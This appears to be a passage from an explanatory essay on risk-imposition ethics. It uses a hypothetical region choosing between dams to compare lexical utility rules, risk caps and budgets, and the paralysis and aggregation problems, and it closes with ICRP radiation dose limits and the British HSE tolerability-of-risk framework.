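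The lexical utility model avoids this by giving each outcome two numbers instead of one. Bartha and DesRoches proposed it in 2021 as a way to state the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against a serious threat before science has fully established it. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, describe how it works. The first number, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't. The second, u₂, is the outcome's ordinary value. To choose between policies:

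1. Calculate the expected value of u₁ for each policy. This is minus the probability of a catastrophe.
2. If one policy has the highest figure, choose it.
3. If several tie, choose the one with the highest expected value of u₂.

The model has no term for consent, but the region can add one by defining a catastrophe as a single event that kills at least 1,000 people who haven't consented. Each policy then gets a pair of expected values:

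| Policy | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.01 | 300 |
| C | −0.0001 | 249 |
| D | 0 | 250 |
| E | 0 | 290 |

A, D and E tie on the first number, and E wins on the second. C ranks above B, as it should.

The model gets this result by dropping one assumption of standard decision theory, continuity. For example, the region might save 400 lives, save 300, or lose the town and end up 9,600 lives worse off. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. For a government that maximises expected lives, that mixture is a 99% chance of the best and a 1% chance of the worst, which is B. No such mixture exists in the lexical model, because a certain gain of 300 is better than a gamble on 400 with any chance at all of losing the town.

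Bartha and DesRoches don't treat this as a rejection of ordinary expected utility. If no possible outcome is a catastrophe, every policy ties on the first number and the model maximises the second. They also hold that officials don't always need exact probabilities. To prefer E to B, officials need only know that B might destroy the town and E can't.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. If the death of even one unconsenting person counts, E's first number is very close to −1, because E is almost certain to kill someone, while B's is still −0.01. The region would choose D, but E would rank last, far behind B. That seems wrong, because B and E have the same expected number of deaths. If the first number counted deaths instead, B and E would tie at −100, and B would win the tie-break by 10.

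In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Bartha and Steel extended the model to cover several catastrophic risks at once. Critics had complained that a government cannot use the precautionary principle to divide its money between different disasters, or between disasters and everything else. Bartha and Steel reply that the lexical model can recommend a balanced budget. This could happen because, once more spending would no longer make a catastrophe less likely, the second number determines where the rest of the money goes.

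Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add further numbers for different kinds of catastrophe, which people can rank as they like. One of their cases is blood donation, from which health agencies have barred men who have sex with men because HIV is more common in that group. Someone who considers both infection and discrimination catastrophic could put either first or allow trade-offs between them. The region might use the same method to rank disasters that people have not agreed to above those that they have. Both kinds would count, so D would score −0.01 on the second number. E would still win, but if the power plant were unavailable, the region would have to choose A and do nothing, because A has no chance of either kind of disaster. The suburb would then lose its dam even though everyone there had agreed to the danger.

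### When experts disagree about the probabilities

So far, every policy has had a single, known probability of disaster. But engineers may disagree about this probability, and no one may be able to say who is right. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) represents this situation with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every event. One event is at least as likely as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability.

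A cap can use the same set. A policy is admissible if its risk stays within the limit under every credible estimate, which in practice means that the highest credible estimate has to pass. Suppose three teams of engineers study the dams:

| Team | Chance that B destroys the town | Chance that C destroys the town |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Second | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
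| Third | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 |

With a disaster cap of 1 in 1,000, both dams fail because the third team's estimates exceed the cap. If the government averaged the estimates instead, C would pass, at about 1 in 1,400, and B would fail, at about 1 in 50. If it excluded a dam only when all three teams' estimates exceeded the cap, even B would pass, because the first team's estimate for B is exactly 1 in 1,000.

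These rules place the burden of proof differently. If every estimate has to pass before the dam can be built, the people who want it have to show that it is safe, whereas if every estimate has to fail before the dam is blocked, the town has to show that it is dangerous. The first rule suits the constraint better, since the region wants to impose the risk and the town has not agreed to it. Averaging the estimates requires weights for the three teams, and people who disagree about which team is right will also disagree about the weights.

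Disaster minimisation requires comparing policies rather than setting a cap. Every team thinks B is more dangerous than C, so the region can still rank C above B, even though the ranges overlap, since the third team's figure for C is higher than the first team's figure for B. If a fourth team thought that C stood on a geological fault and was more dangerous than B, the region could no longer rank the two, but a cap would still give an answer.

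If a policy must satisfy the constraint under every credible estimate of the risk, an additional estimate can remove policies from the admissible set but can never restore one. Opponents of a dam therefore have a reason to look for the engineer with the most alarming estimate, and its supporters have a reason to keep new studies from starting. To prevent this, the government needs to set a test for credibility before anyone knows which dam will benefit. It might accept only estimates from methods that have predicted past failures reasonably well, but that test gives little help if engineers have no such methods for a new technology.

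The rule also becomes stricter as knowledge gets worse, whereas Stewart finds it plausible that greater uncertainty should usually leave more options acceptable, because it gives fewer grounds for rejecting any of them. The two ideas can apply at different stages. Suppose D and E have both passed the cap, and experts agree that D would save a net 250 lives but put E's figure at either 230 or 290. Both policies may then be acceptable, because the experts cannot say which has the greater benefit, but it doesn't follow that uncertainty about the danger to the town should count in the dam's favour.

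### A worked case with real data

*Conformal Risk Sharing* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) optimises a policy under a limit on financial harm to its participants. They face occasional large costs, such as losses from heavy rain, and can share them. Sharing protects the people with the worst luck, but it may raise the bills of those who are usually safe, and they will leave if it does.

The baseline is that everyone pays their own costs. Under the sharing policy, each person keeps part of their own cost and puts the rest into a pool. The optimiser chooses how large a share to pool. Kazlauskaite summarises each person's position by a cap, a figure that their bill should stay below with, for example, 90% probability. If everyone counts equally, the constraint is

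average increase in people's caps ≤ ε × average cap in the baseline

A decrease for one person, however large, doesn't cancel out an increase for another. The organisers choose ε, the harm budget, and may also ignore increases below some small amount.

The procedure divides the past data into three parts. It uses the first to work out who should share with whom, if the organisers haven't already decided, and the second to find the most useful amount of sharing that seems to stay within the harm budget. The third is for a final check. With 35 years of data in that part and a 90% guarantee, each person's cap is the third-highest bill they would have had in those years. If the increases in the caps exceed the budget, the group goes back to the baseline, where everyone pays their own costs.

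Kazlauskaite tested the procedure on rainfall records for 1,120 places in central Europe from 1950 to 2024. With a harm budget of 20%, pooling across the whole area reduced the caps by 27% on average, and by nearly half for the riskiest tenth of places. Among 153 households in a Portuguese energy cooperative, a budget of 20% allowed a 51% reduction in caps, while a budget of 5% allowed a 20% reduction. The tighter budget was therefore measurably more restrictive, as a tighter personal cap is in the region. In simulated data, the final check rejected about a quarter of the sharing policies.

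But a harm budget for the whole group is weaker than a limit for each person. Suppose 100 households each have a baseline cap of £100, and the budget is 20%. The average increase can be up to £20, so the budget allows the entire £2,000 increase to fall on one household. Setting ε at zero would protect everyone, since nobody's cap could rise, but Kazlauskaite says this is usually impossible with limited data.

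The guarantee also covers each person separately, so one storm could still push many people's bills over their caps in the same year. Kazlauskaite offers a separate guarantee for the group's total. The region also needs two tests, because a personal cap doesn't distinguish 10,000 people who face independent risks from 10,000 people who live below one dam.

All these guarantees depend on the future resembling the data. When Kazlauskaite set caps from earlier years and tested them on later ones, bills under the area-wide pool stayed below the caps 74% to 87% of the time, not the intended 90%, depending on how many years went into the calculation. Losses were about 50% higher in the second half of the record than in the first. Kazlauskaite recommends recalculating the caps regularly.

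A more basic obstacle for rare disasters is that the records are too short. A guarantee that may fail 1 time in 10 needs at least 9 comparable past years, and by the same formula, one that may fail only 1 time in 1,000 needs at least 999. No dam has records that long, so engineers who want to show that a dam meets the disaster cap have to rely on models of how dams fail.

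## Small risks that add up, and choices with no acceptable option

In the table of policies, D passes the zero-risk rule because everyone who faces its danger has agreed. No real dam would pass, because lorries would carry cement past the houses of people who have not consented, and each trip would have some chance of killing a child. Smith gives a more trivial example in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Anyone who makes toast runs a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, so if every added risk needs consent, making toast requires the neighbour's permission.

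The zero-risk rule leads to the paralysis problem. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people who must "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move", in case they kill someone. In the region, the rule would permit only option A, which passes only because doing nothing is the baseline.

Hansson answers that people may expose one another to such risks within a fair system that benefits them all. The more common answer is to permit risks below some threshold, as the personal cap and the disaster cap do. Both caps allow people to make toast and drive lorries, but they apply to each action separately.

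### How permitted risks add up

If someone repeats an action n times, and each time has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk each time | Chance of disaster in 10 repetitions | In 100 repetitions | Repetitions until disaster is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 6,932 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 693 |
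| 2% | 18% | 87% | 35 |

Suppose the region wants to build eleven dams like C, each above a different town. Each dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying its town, well within the disaster cap of 1 in 1,000. All eleven pass if officials consider them one by one, but the same dams with the same risks fail if the government proposes them as a single programme, because the chance of losing at least one town is about 1.1 in 1,000.

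Risks to a single person add up too. A thousand policies that each add 1 in 100,000 to someone's chance of death would each fall within the personal cap, but together they would add almost 1 in 100, as much as B.

A personal cap also doesn't account for how many people face a risk. Smith discusses an example by the philosopher David McCarthy, in which someone wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Dumping it in a river would give each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. The personal cap forbids using the pond but permits using the river, even though dumping the chemical in the river has a 63% chance of harming somebody if the risks are independent.

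### Lee-Stronach's conditions and results

Lee-Stronach investigates whether any rule with an absolute moral constraint can deal sensibly with risk. A sensible rule, on this account, has to meet five conditions:

- **Action guidance:** every available act is either permissible or impermissible.
- **Impermissible risk:** some acts are impermissible even though they are not certain to break the constraint.
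- **Permissible risk:** some acts are permissible even though they might break it.
- **Moral equivalence:** acts that are morally the same, in situations that are morally the same, get the same verdict.
- **Moral dominance:** if someone must choose between two acts that do equal good, and one is less wrongful, only that one is permissible.

The zero-risk rule fails the third condition, and a rule that forbids only certain harm fails the second.

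The first result concerns rules that judge an act by its own risk alone, as the caps do. No such rule can meet the first four conditions. The proof has three steps:

1. The rule forbids some risks and permits others, so there must be a line between them.
2. Take a series of acts that the rule permits. Describing the series as one plan changes nothing of moral importance, so by moral equivalence the rule must permit the plan.
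3. If the series is long enough, the plan's risk is over the line, so the rule must forbid it.

The plan would be both permissible and impermissible, which violates the condition of action guidance. Measuring risk by expected harm or by the spread of possible outcomes doesn't help, because these can also build up over a long series.

The second step also assumes what Lee-Stronach calls moral separability, which means that each morally relevant feature of an act contributes the same value whatever other features the act has. Someone who rejects this assumption can say that the eleventh dam is wrong because the region already has ten. Another response is to insist on one correct level of description, such as the single construction project. Lee-Stronach warns that this choice may look like an excuse invented to save the rule. It would also be easy to exploit, since a developer could split one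 dangerous scheme into a dozen apparently safe ones.

The second result replaces moral equivalence with moral dominance. Suppose the region must choose between two dams that would save equally many lives. One has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a town, and the other has a 1 in 20 chance. The disaster cap forbids both, but the safer dam is permissible by moral dominance, so the two principles again conflict over the same act. A rule that applies to each act without comparing it with the alternatives cannot rank one forbidden act above another.

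The region could instead use a rule that does compare them, giving each violation of the constraint a large negative value and choosing the policy with the highest expected moral value. Lee-Stronach's third result is that no such rule preserves the constraint if moral value is separable. Each extra benefit adds to the total, so enough of them will outweigh any finite penalty. The heavy penalty on unconsented deaths failed for this reason.

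The fourth result is positive, showing that at least two kinds of rule keep the constraint and meet all five conditions. One is lexical, like disaster minimisation, and considers benefits only when policies tie on wrongfulness. The other adds everything up as usual but limits how much moral value benefits can have when they compete with a wrong.

### What the two rules cost

The lexical rule only minimally satisfies the condition of permissible risk. It permits a risky act if every alternative is at least as risky, but it requires any option that is even slightly safer, however much good the riskier act would do. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith considers driving to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend. If preventing deaths has lexical priority over preventing headaches, nobody may make the trip, however many friends have headaches, because the driver might kill someone.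 The rule therefore still leads to paralysis in most of the cases where paralysis was a problem.

A bounded rule is less strict. Suppose officials score the loss of a town at −100,000 points and cap the benefits of building dams below 500. B's 1% chance of destroying the town then subtracts 1,000 points, so no number of lives saved could justify building B. C's 1 in 10,000 chance subtracts only 10 points, so the region can build C.

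A bounded rule can also stop risks from accumulating. Let the benefits of n dams like C, each above a different town, be worth

500n / (n + 2) points

This total rises with every dam but never reaches 500. The first dam adds 167 points, the eighth adds 11 and the ninth adds 9. Each dam also causes 10 points of expected harm, so the region stops after the eighth.

The drawback is that the 250 people the ninth dam would save count for about a twentieth as much as the 250 people the first dam saved. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that this needs justification, since it is unclear why a benefit to one person should matter less because others have benefited too.

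Barrington makes a similar objection to an earlier bounded theory. The president of a charity is driving to work to approve a plan that will save 5 million lives, and can choose between two cars. One would save another life by removing carbon from the air, but cost $1 more to drive. Under that theory, the additional life is worth less than the dollar because the 5 million lives have already brought the total close to its limit. Lee-Stronach's version limits only benefits that compete with a wrong, so it might avoid this result if driving were harmless, but either car could kill a pedestrian.

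Lee-Stronach defends both rules by rejecting moral separability. On this view, the moral value of doing good depends partly or wholly on not committing certain wrongs to achieve it. Lee-Stronach finds the idea in Kant, who held that a good will was the condition of every other good, including happiness. If this is right, the region cannot use the 400 lives that B saves to justify what it does to the town. This is a reasonable account of when a government deserves credit, but it is less persuasive from the point of view of the 400, whose lives are worth just as much to them whichever policy saves them.

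### Stefánsson's trilemma

A lexical rule needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson argues that the rule will have one of three bad consequences wherever that line is drawn.

Imagine a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. It considers 1,000 extra patients in intensive care a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 999, so a large enough economic gain could justify staying open. Then another expert, whom the advisers consider the least trustworthy of the group, predicts 1,000. Because there is a slight chance that this expert is right, no economic gain can now justify staying open, even though the new prediction is only one patient higher.

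The government might reply that it has exactly 999 intensive-care beds, but then only one patient would go without. If that patient were chosen at random, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing out, which Stefánsson thinks is far too small a difference to justify such a drastic change.

The alternative is to make the line vague, so that one more patient never turns an ordinary outcome into a catastrophe. The government's ranking of policies can then be circular. Each policy in a long series could add one patient and enough economic gain to make up for it, so each would be better than the one before. But the last policy leads to 10,000 patients, which is clearly a catastrophe, so the first policy is better than the last, whatever the gain.

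It could break the circle by saying that, somewhere in the middle, there is no fact about which of two neighbouring policies is better. If it may choose either, it can still move around the whole circle one step at a time. If it may choose neither, and there are no other options, no choice is permissible.

Human extinction may escape this argument because it is all or nothing. A society that nearly died out is still there, and the difference may be one of kind. (Stefánsson allows that even this is open to doubt, since extinction could be bad because fewer people will ever live, which is a matter of degree.)

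Stefánsson therefore gives a second version of the argument, based on probability instead of severity. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity, with the biochemistry professor Otto Rössler among the most vocal. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been absolutely certain that Rössler was wrong. A lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, however small the chance of disaster and however valuable the results. Applied to extinction, the rule is equivalent to Nick Bostrom's "maxipok", the principle that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome.

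If CERN had ignored any probability below a fixed threshold, a second dissenting professor might have raised its estimate from just below the threshold to just above it, with the same drastic effect as the maverick health expert. If the threshold were vague, circular preferences would return. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government ever larger increases in national income, each with a slightly higher chance of extinction. Each offer seems better than the last, until the risk is plainly too great to ignore.

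The caps have thresholds as sharp as those of lexical rules, though they are not lexical rules themselves. The disaster cap permits a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a town but forbids a 1 in 999 chance, whatever the benefits. A sharp line still seems the least bad of the three outcomes. Speed limits draw one too, although driving at 31 miles per hour is not vastly more dangerous than driving at 30. But a driver who goes one mile per hour too fast has done hardly anything wrong, and a good enough reason would excuse it. If the cap works like a speed limit, enormous benefits should excuse a slight breach of it. Its defenders can reply that officials who could make exceptions would make too many, but that argument is about how governments behave, not what the town's residents are owed.

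Stefánsson also grants that a lexical rule may work better in practice than calculating expected utility. The argument depends on very precise predictions, which governments rarely have in an emergency.

### When every option breaks the rule

If a government can always stay at the baseline, at least one policy will satisfy the personal cap, because staying put adds no risk. But the baseline may be something the government cannot provide. Take the town below the crumbling dam again, where people are entitled to a chance of collapse of no more than 0.1%. Suppose that nobody can safely drain the old dam or move the town, and that these are the only options:

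| Option | Chance of destroying the town | Expected deaths in the town | Lives saved by the extra water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old dam | 5% | 500 | 0 |
| Replace it with B | 1% | 100 | 400 |
| Replace it with G, a lower dam | 0.9% | 90 | 200 |

All three exceed what the town is entitled to. If the constraint allows no more than that, no option is permissible. Doctors can be in the same position. Smith's doctor had three drugs that might each kill the patient, but the disease was certain to kill the patient if the doctor did nothing.

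The government could choose G, the option that violates the constraint least. This satisfies moral dominance and is clearly better than leaving the old dam. But compared with B, G gives up 200 lives to prevent 10 expected deaths in the town. When every option breaks the constraint, a rule based only on the size of the violation can sacrifice as many lives as disaster minimisation.

Relaxing the limit to 1% would allow both B and G, and the government would then choose B for its benefits. This looks like the better decision, but it gives governments a reason to create emergencies. A government that wanted B could choose not to look for safer designs and then argue that nothing met the original limit.

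Barrington describes another problem with limits that move to suit the options. Suppose a clinician ignores any risk below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and a pink dose has a 1 in a million chance. The clinician ignores both risks and so has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. If the limit moves to between the two risks, the clinician ranks the ordinary dose above no vaccine, and no vaccine above the pink dose. Then a blue dose becomes available that is ten times safer than the ordinary one. The clinician will prefer it only if the limit moves again, to below 1 in 100 million. But then the clinician ranks no vaccine above the ordinary dose, although nothing about either has changed. A government would do better to fix an emergency limit in advance, along with the conditions for using it.

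The government could also accept that it faces a dilemma, in which every option wrongs the town. Lee-Stronach considers a rule defective if it stops there, because people in a dilemma still have to act, and a 1% chance of disaster is better than a 5% chance. But the government can build the better dam and still admit that it has wronged the residents, who would then keep a claim to warning sirens, compensation and a safer dam as soon as one is possible. That seems right, particularly if the government's own neglect left it without a good option.

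### A risk budget

A risk budget limits the total risk from a series of policies. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each policy destroys a town, and the risks are independent, the policies are within a budget of T when

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ T

For small risks, the left side is nearly the sum of the p's. With a budget of 1 in 1,000, the region could build ten dams like C but not an eleventh. It would no longer matter whether the government proposed the dams separately or together.

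The eleventh dam may be identical to the first, so officials can't judge it by its own risk alone and must also know what else the region has done and will do. Stefánsson notes the same difficulty for the precautionary principle, which may permit each of a set of chemicals but forbid the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact. A regulator can apply such a principle safely only if it takes all past and future decisions into account.

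A budget also favours whoever applies first. If ten mediocre dams have used it up, the region must refuse an eleventh that would save 5,000 lives. Officials could reserve some of the budget, but they would have to guess what later projects would need it. If several governments or companies endanger the same people, they would also have to agree on how to share one budget. Otherwise, each would use the full amount.

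The hardest question is how long a budget should last. If the region allows itself a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50% after 693 years. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000 for ever, the yearly amounts have to shrink. The first generation could use half the budget, the next a quarter, and so on, but the tenth would get only about 1 in a million. It is hard to see why people born later should be allowed so much less risk.

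A separate budget for each person's lifetime avoids that unfairness and suits the personal cap, because each person's complaint is about their own risk. But it would not protect humanity as a whole. If each generation accepted a new 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, no one would face more than a small risk, but humanity would probably go extinct within 693 generations.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

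Some philosophers would keep lexical rules but ignore, or "discount", outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. The driver could then set off for the pharmacy without counting the remote chance of a fatal crash. Critics object that the result depends on how people divide up the outcomes.

Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, of which 10 are poisonous and the rest relieve headaches. Someone wants to give a friend a pill at random and ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million. If "the friend takes poison" is a single outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the risk of poisoning is ignored. But each painkiller then has the same probability, so every outcome is ignored.

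Choosing one official way of dividing outcomes doesn't solve the problem. In an example of Barrington's, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. If the first missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. The second would hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, one containing 99 civilians and the other 101. These two outcomes are different, so it is natural to list them separately, at 0.2% each. If the commanders ignore probabilities below 0.3%, only the second is allowed to fire.

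This objection doesn't apply to the caps, because they exclude risky policies instead of ignoring unlikely outcomes. Suppose a dam could fail in twenty different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. Someone who ignored anything below 1 in 1,000 would treat the dam as perfectly safe. The disaster cap applies to the combined probability of all twenty, about 1 in 100, so it excludes the dam.

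Barrington proposes a rule of the same kind, called "filtered maximization". The decision-maker gives each violation of a duty a negative value based on its seriousness, multiplies that value by the violation's probability, and rules out any act whose total is too low. They then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. This filter accounts for the size of the disaster, unlike a simple cap on probability. Barrington gives the example of a car wired so that a crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons. Even if this car is no more likely to crash than an ordinary one, the filter rules out driving it but allows driving the ordinary car.

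But the filter treats B and E alike, because each has 100 expected deaths among people who have not consented. It would also be extremely strict for governments. In Barrington's example, the limit for one act is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. A policy that exposed a million people could then add no more than 1 in 10 billion to each person's chance of death. That would rule out C as well as B and E.

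### Risk as abnormality

Smith would change how risk itself is measured. Suppose someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000. With enough revolvers, it would be lower than the chance of killing a neighbour by making toast. A bystander could still rightly use force to stop the shooter, but not to stop someone making toast.

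McCarthy explains this by saying that the shooter intends to impose a risk and the person making toast does not. Smith replies with the example of a person whose toaster is broken, and who plays the same game only because someone has offered a slice of toast in return. This person wants only the toast, but the act is hardly any better.

For Smith, the important difference is how much explanation a death would need. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so no special explanation is needed if it is in the one that fires. If making toast started a fatal fire, there would have to be some further explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. A harm is a high risk in this sense if it would be one of the normal results of the action. Smith suggests that people have a right not to face such risks, possibly because someone who causes an abnormal harm is not fully responsible for it.

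Outcomes get ranks, starting at 0 for those that need no special explanation. For two outcomes X and Y that cannot both happen, the two kinds of risk combine differently:

probability of X or Y = probability of X + probability of Y

abnormality of X or Y = the lower of their two abnormalities

Dividing an outcome cannot make every part of it negligible. If someone picks a pill at random, taking any particular pill is as normal as taking any other, so the possibility of taking a poisonous one is never negligible, even if only one pill in a billion is poisonous.

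The same formula prevents abnormal risks from adding up to a normal one. If a burst at any given dam would be abnormal, then a burst at one or more of the eleven would be abnormal too, so the dams get the same verdict separately and together. This removes the inconsistency only because the number of dams plays no part in the measure. The verdict would be the same for 693 dams, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting, even though a disaster would then be more likely than not.

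Smith admits that an outcome can be both probable and abnormal, and calls it troubling that a rule could treat such an outcome as negligible. In Smith's modified river case, fences and trespass laws keep people away from the water, so it would be abnormal for any particular person to be poisoned. But among a million people, there could still be a 63% chance that somebody climbs a fence and is harmed. Stefánsson adds that the ranks are precise enough for a tiny difference to have extreme effects here too.

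Dams are an awkward case for this account. If B's 1% chance of bursting comes from ordinary variation in rainfall, a flood would be a normal result, and the town has a complaint. If the risk comes from a possible hidden flaw in the foundations, a flood would need a special explanation, and the region may be free to build. The town is in equal danger either way. E could be harder to justify than B on this account, because deaths from pollution are a normal result of running a power plant.

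Smith mentions that we could recognise both rights, so that a risk is unacceptable if it is either too probable or too normal. That would rule out B as too probable and E as too normal. The region would then choose D, but risks that are improbable and abnormal enough to break neither rule could still add up.

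## Safety rules that set limits before weighing costs and benefits

Regulators already reject some options as too dangerous, whatever their benefits, and compare costs and benefits only among the rest. Most of their limits resemble the personal cap, which restricts the risk a policy may add for any one person, or the disaster cap, which restricts the chance of a mass accident. Few of these limits require the consent of the people at risk.

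### Radiation doses

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity whose advice forms the basis of virtually all national rules on radiation. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) has three principles:

1. **Justification:** a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
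2. **Optimisation:** planners should keep doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable, allowing for economic and social factors. Engineers call this rule ALARA.
3. **Dose limits:** no one's total dose from regulated sources should exceed a fixed figure.

Projects therefore face a test of their benefits before any limit applies, but that test is easy to pass. According to ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, the ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, and considers finding the best alternative to be outside the responsibility of radiation authorities. A project that passes must still stay within the dose limits, however large its benefits.

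The unit of dose is the millisievert (mSv), which allows for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of different organs. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* lists the main limits:

| Part of the body | Workers, per year | Public, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 mSv on average over five years, and never more than 50 | 1 mSv |
| Lens of the eye | 20 mSv on average over five years, and never more than 50 | 15 mSv |
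| Skin | 500 mSv | 50 mSv |

The ICRP puts the risk of cancer and hereditary disease at about 5% per 1,000 mSv, and assumes that the risk rises in proportion to the dose even at small doses. A year at the public limit therefore carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and a year at the workers' limit about 1 in 1,000. A member of the public who received the maximum every year for 70 years would have a risk of 0.35%, and a worker who received the maximum every year for 40 years would have a risk of 4%. The worker's risk is four times the risk to each person below dam B, although the ICRP's figure also covers illnesses that people survive.

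These limits protect individuals when optimisation would concentrate the dose on them. Suppose a plant needs the same repair every year. Ten workers could share the job and receive 5 mSv each, a total of 50, or one specialist could do it faster and receive 30. Using the specialist gives a lower total, but 30 mSv every year exceeds the limit for workers, so the plant has to share the job out. The ICRP likewise supports restricting individual doses to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes".

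The yearly limit covers each person's combined dose from all regulated sources, so two power plants can't each give the same neighbour 1 mSv. Planners also set a lower ceiling, called a dose constraint, for each source, and reject any design that would exceed it. If a plant exceeds its constraint after it opens, the ICRP wants an investigation but does not think regulators must always act.

Consent changes some of these rules. Patients have no dose limit, because a limit might prevent useful treatment. Regulators may relax the limits for informed volunteers in an urgent rescue, and for people who knowingly care for a patient treated with radioactive material. But a worker may not accept 60 mSv a year for double pay, even willingly, so the ICRP is stricter here than the constraint. Once a worker declares a pregnancy, the fetus should receive no more than about 1 mSv during the rest of it,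 which is about the same protection that members of the public get. This makes sense if workers have a higher limit partly because they chose the job, since the fetus did not choose it.

Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, argue that authorities should be more cautious about giving workers less protection than the public. They cite an earlier writer, Silini, who wanted equal protection for both groups. The objection to protecting workers less is strongest where they know little about the risk or have no other job available, because taking the job is then poor evidence of consent.

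The dose limits apply only to doses that planners are certain people will receive, so they do not cover possible accidents. For those, the ICRP tells designers to assess the probability and add safeguards to match. The limits would apply to the pollution from power plant E if it were radioactive, but they would not by themselves stop a reactor that released almost nothing in normal use and had a 1% chance of destroying a town.

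In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, and gave it eighteen months to issue final rules. If the Commission dropped ALARA but kept the dose limits, companies would have no duty to reduce doses already below the limit, even if a cheap shield would halve them. The scientific dispute is much older. Shrader-Frechette and Persson report that in 1996 the Health Physics Society, a professional body, advised against estimating risks numerically for doses below 50 mSv in a year or 100 mSv in a lifetime, because the evidence was too weak. Exposing people to such doses would shift no risk if the doses were harmless, but if the effects are merely unknown, the people exposed still have reason to want the doses kept low.

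### The British limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers from work in Britain, including dangers to the public. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sets out its "tolerability of risk" framework, which sorts risks into three bands:

| Yearly chance of death | HSE's approach |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
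| From there down to 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, and usually needs no further action |

A company whose neighbours face a risk of 1 in 11,000 must therefore still reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable". HSE takes the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. This is a form of cost-benefit analysis, but HSE can favour safety by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

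Under a separate criterion for mass accidents, HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk to the surrounding population was just tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore based on the risk one government was prepared to accept, which may be more than the residents would have agreed to. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit.

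If each of the invented region's projects lasts 50 years, the people below B face a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's limit for the public. The yearly risks from C and E are 1 in 500,000, which is tolerable if the region can't reasonably reduce them. D is as dangerous as B, but it might pass because HSE's limit is for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", and everyone below D agreed to the risk.

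The criterion for mass accidents would be much stricter for the dams. HSE warns that it may not suit burst dams, but if the region used it anyway and reduced the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 10,000 people could have a chance of no more than 1 in a million a year. B and D would exceed that limit by a factor of 200, and C by a factor of two. The region would build E, and the suburb's unanimous consent to D would make no difference, because the limit depends on the number of deaths and not on who accepted the danger.

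HSE describes all these figures as guidelines and admits that the individual limits "rarely bite". For example, the death rate in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) in 1999–2000 was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. Outright bans are also rare. HSE's examples are 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, and certain lead glazes for pottery. Yet HSE also thinks society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". This is close to the zero-risk rule, though HSE attaches no number to it.

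Costs also influence where HSE sets its limits. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, HSE generally advises against it if the residents' risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. That is a tenth of the limit for the general public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing site safer. This is sensible if the aim is to save lives cheaply, but someone who already lives beside the plant has at least as good a complaint as someone who might move there.

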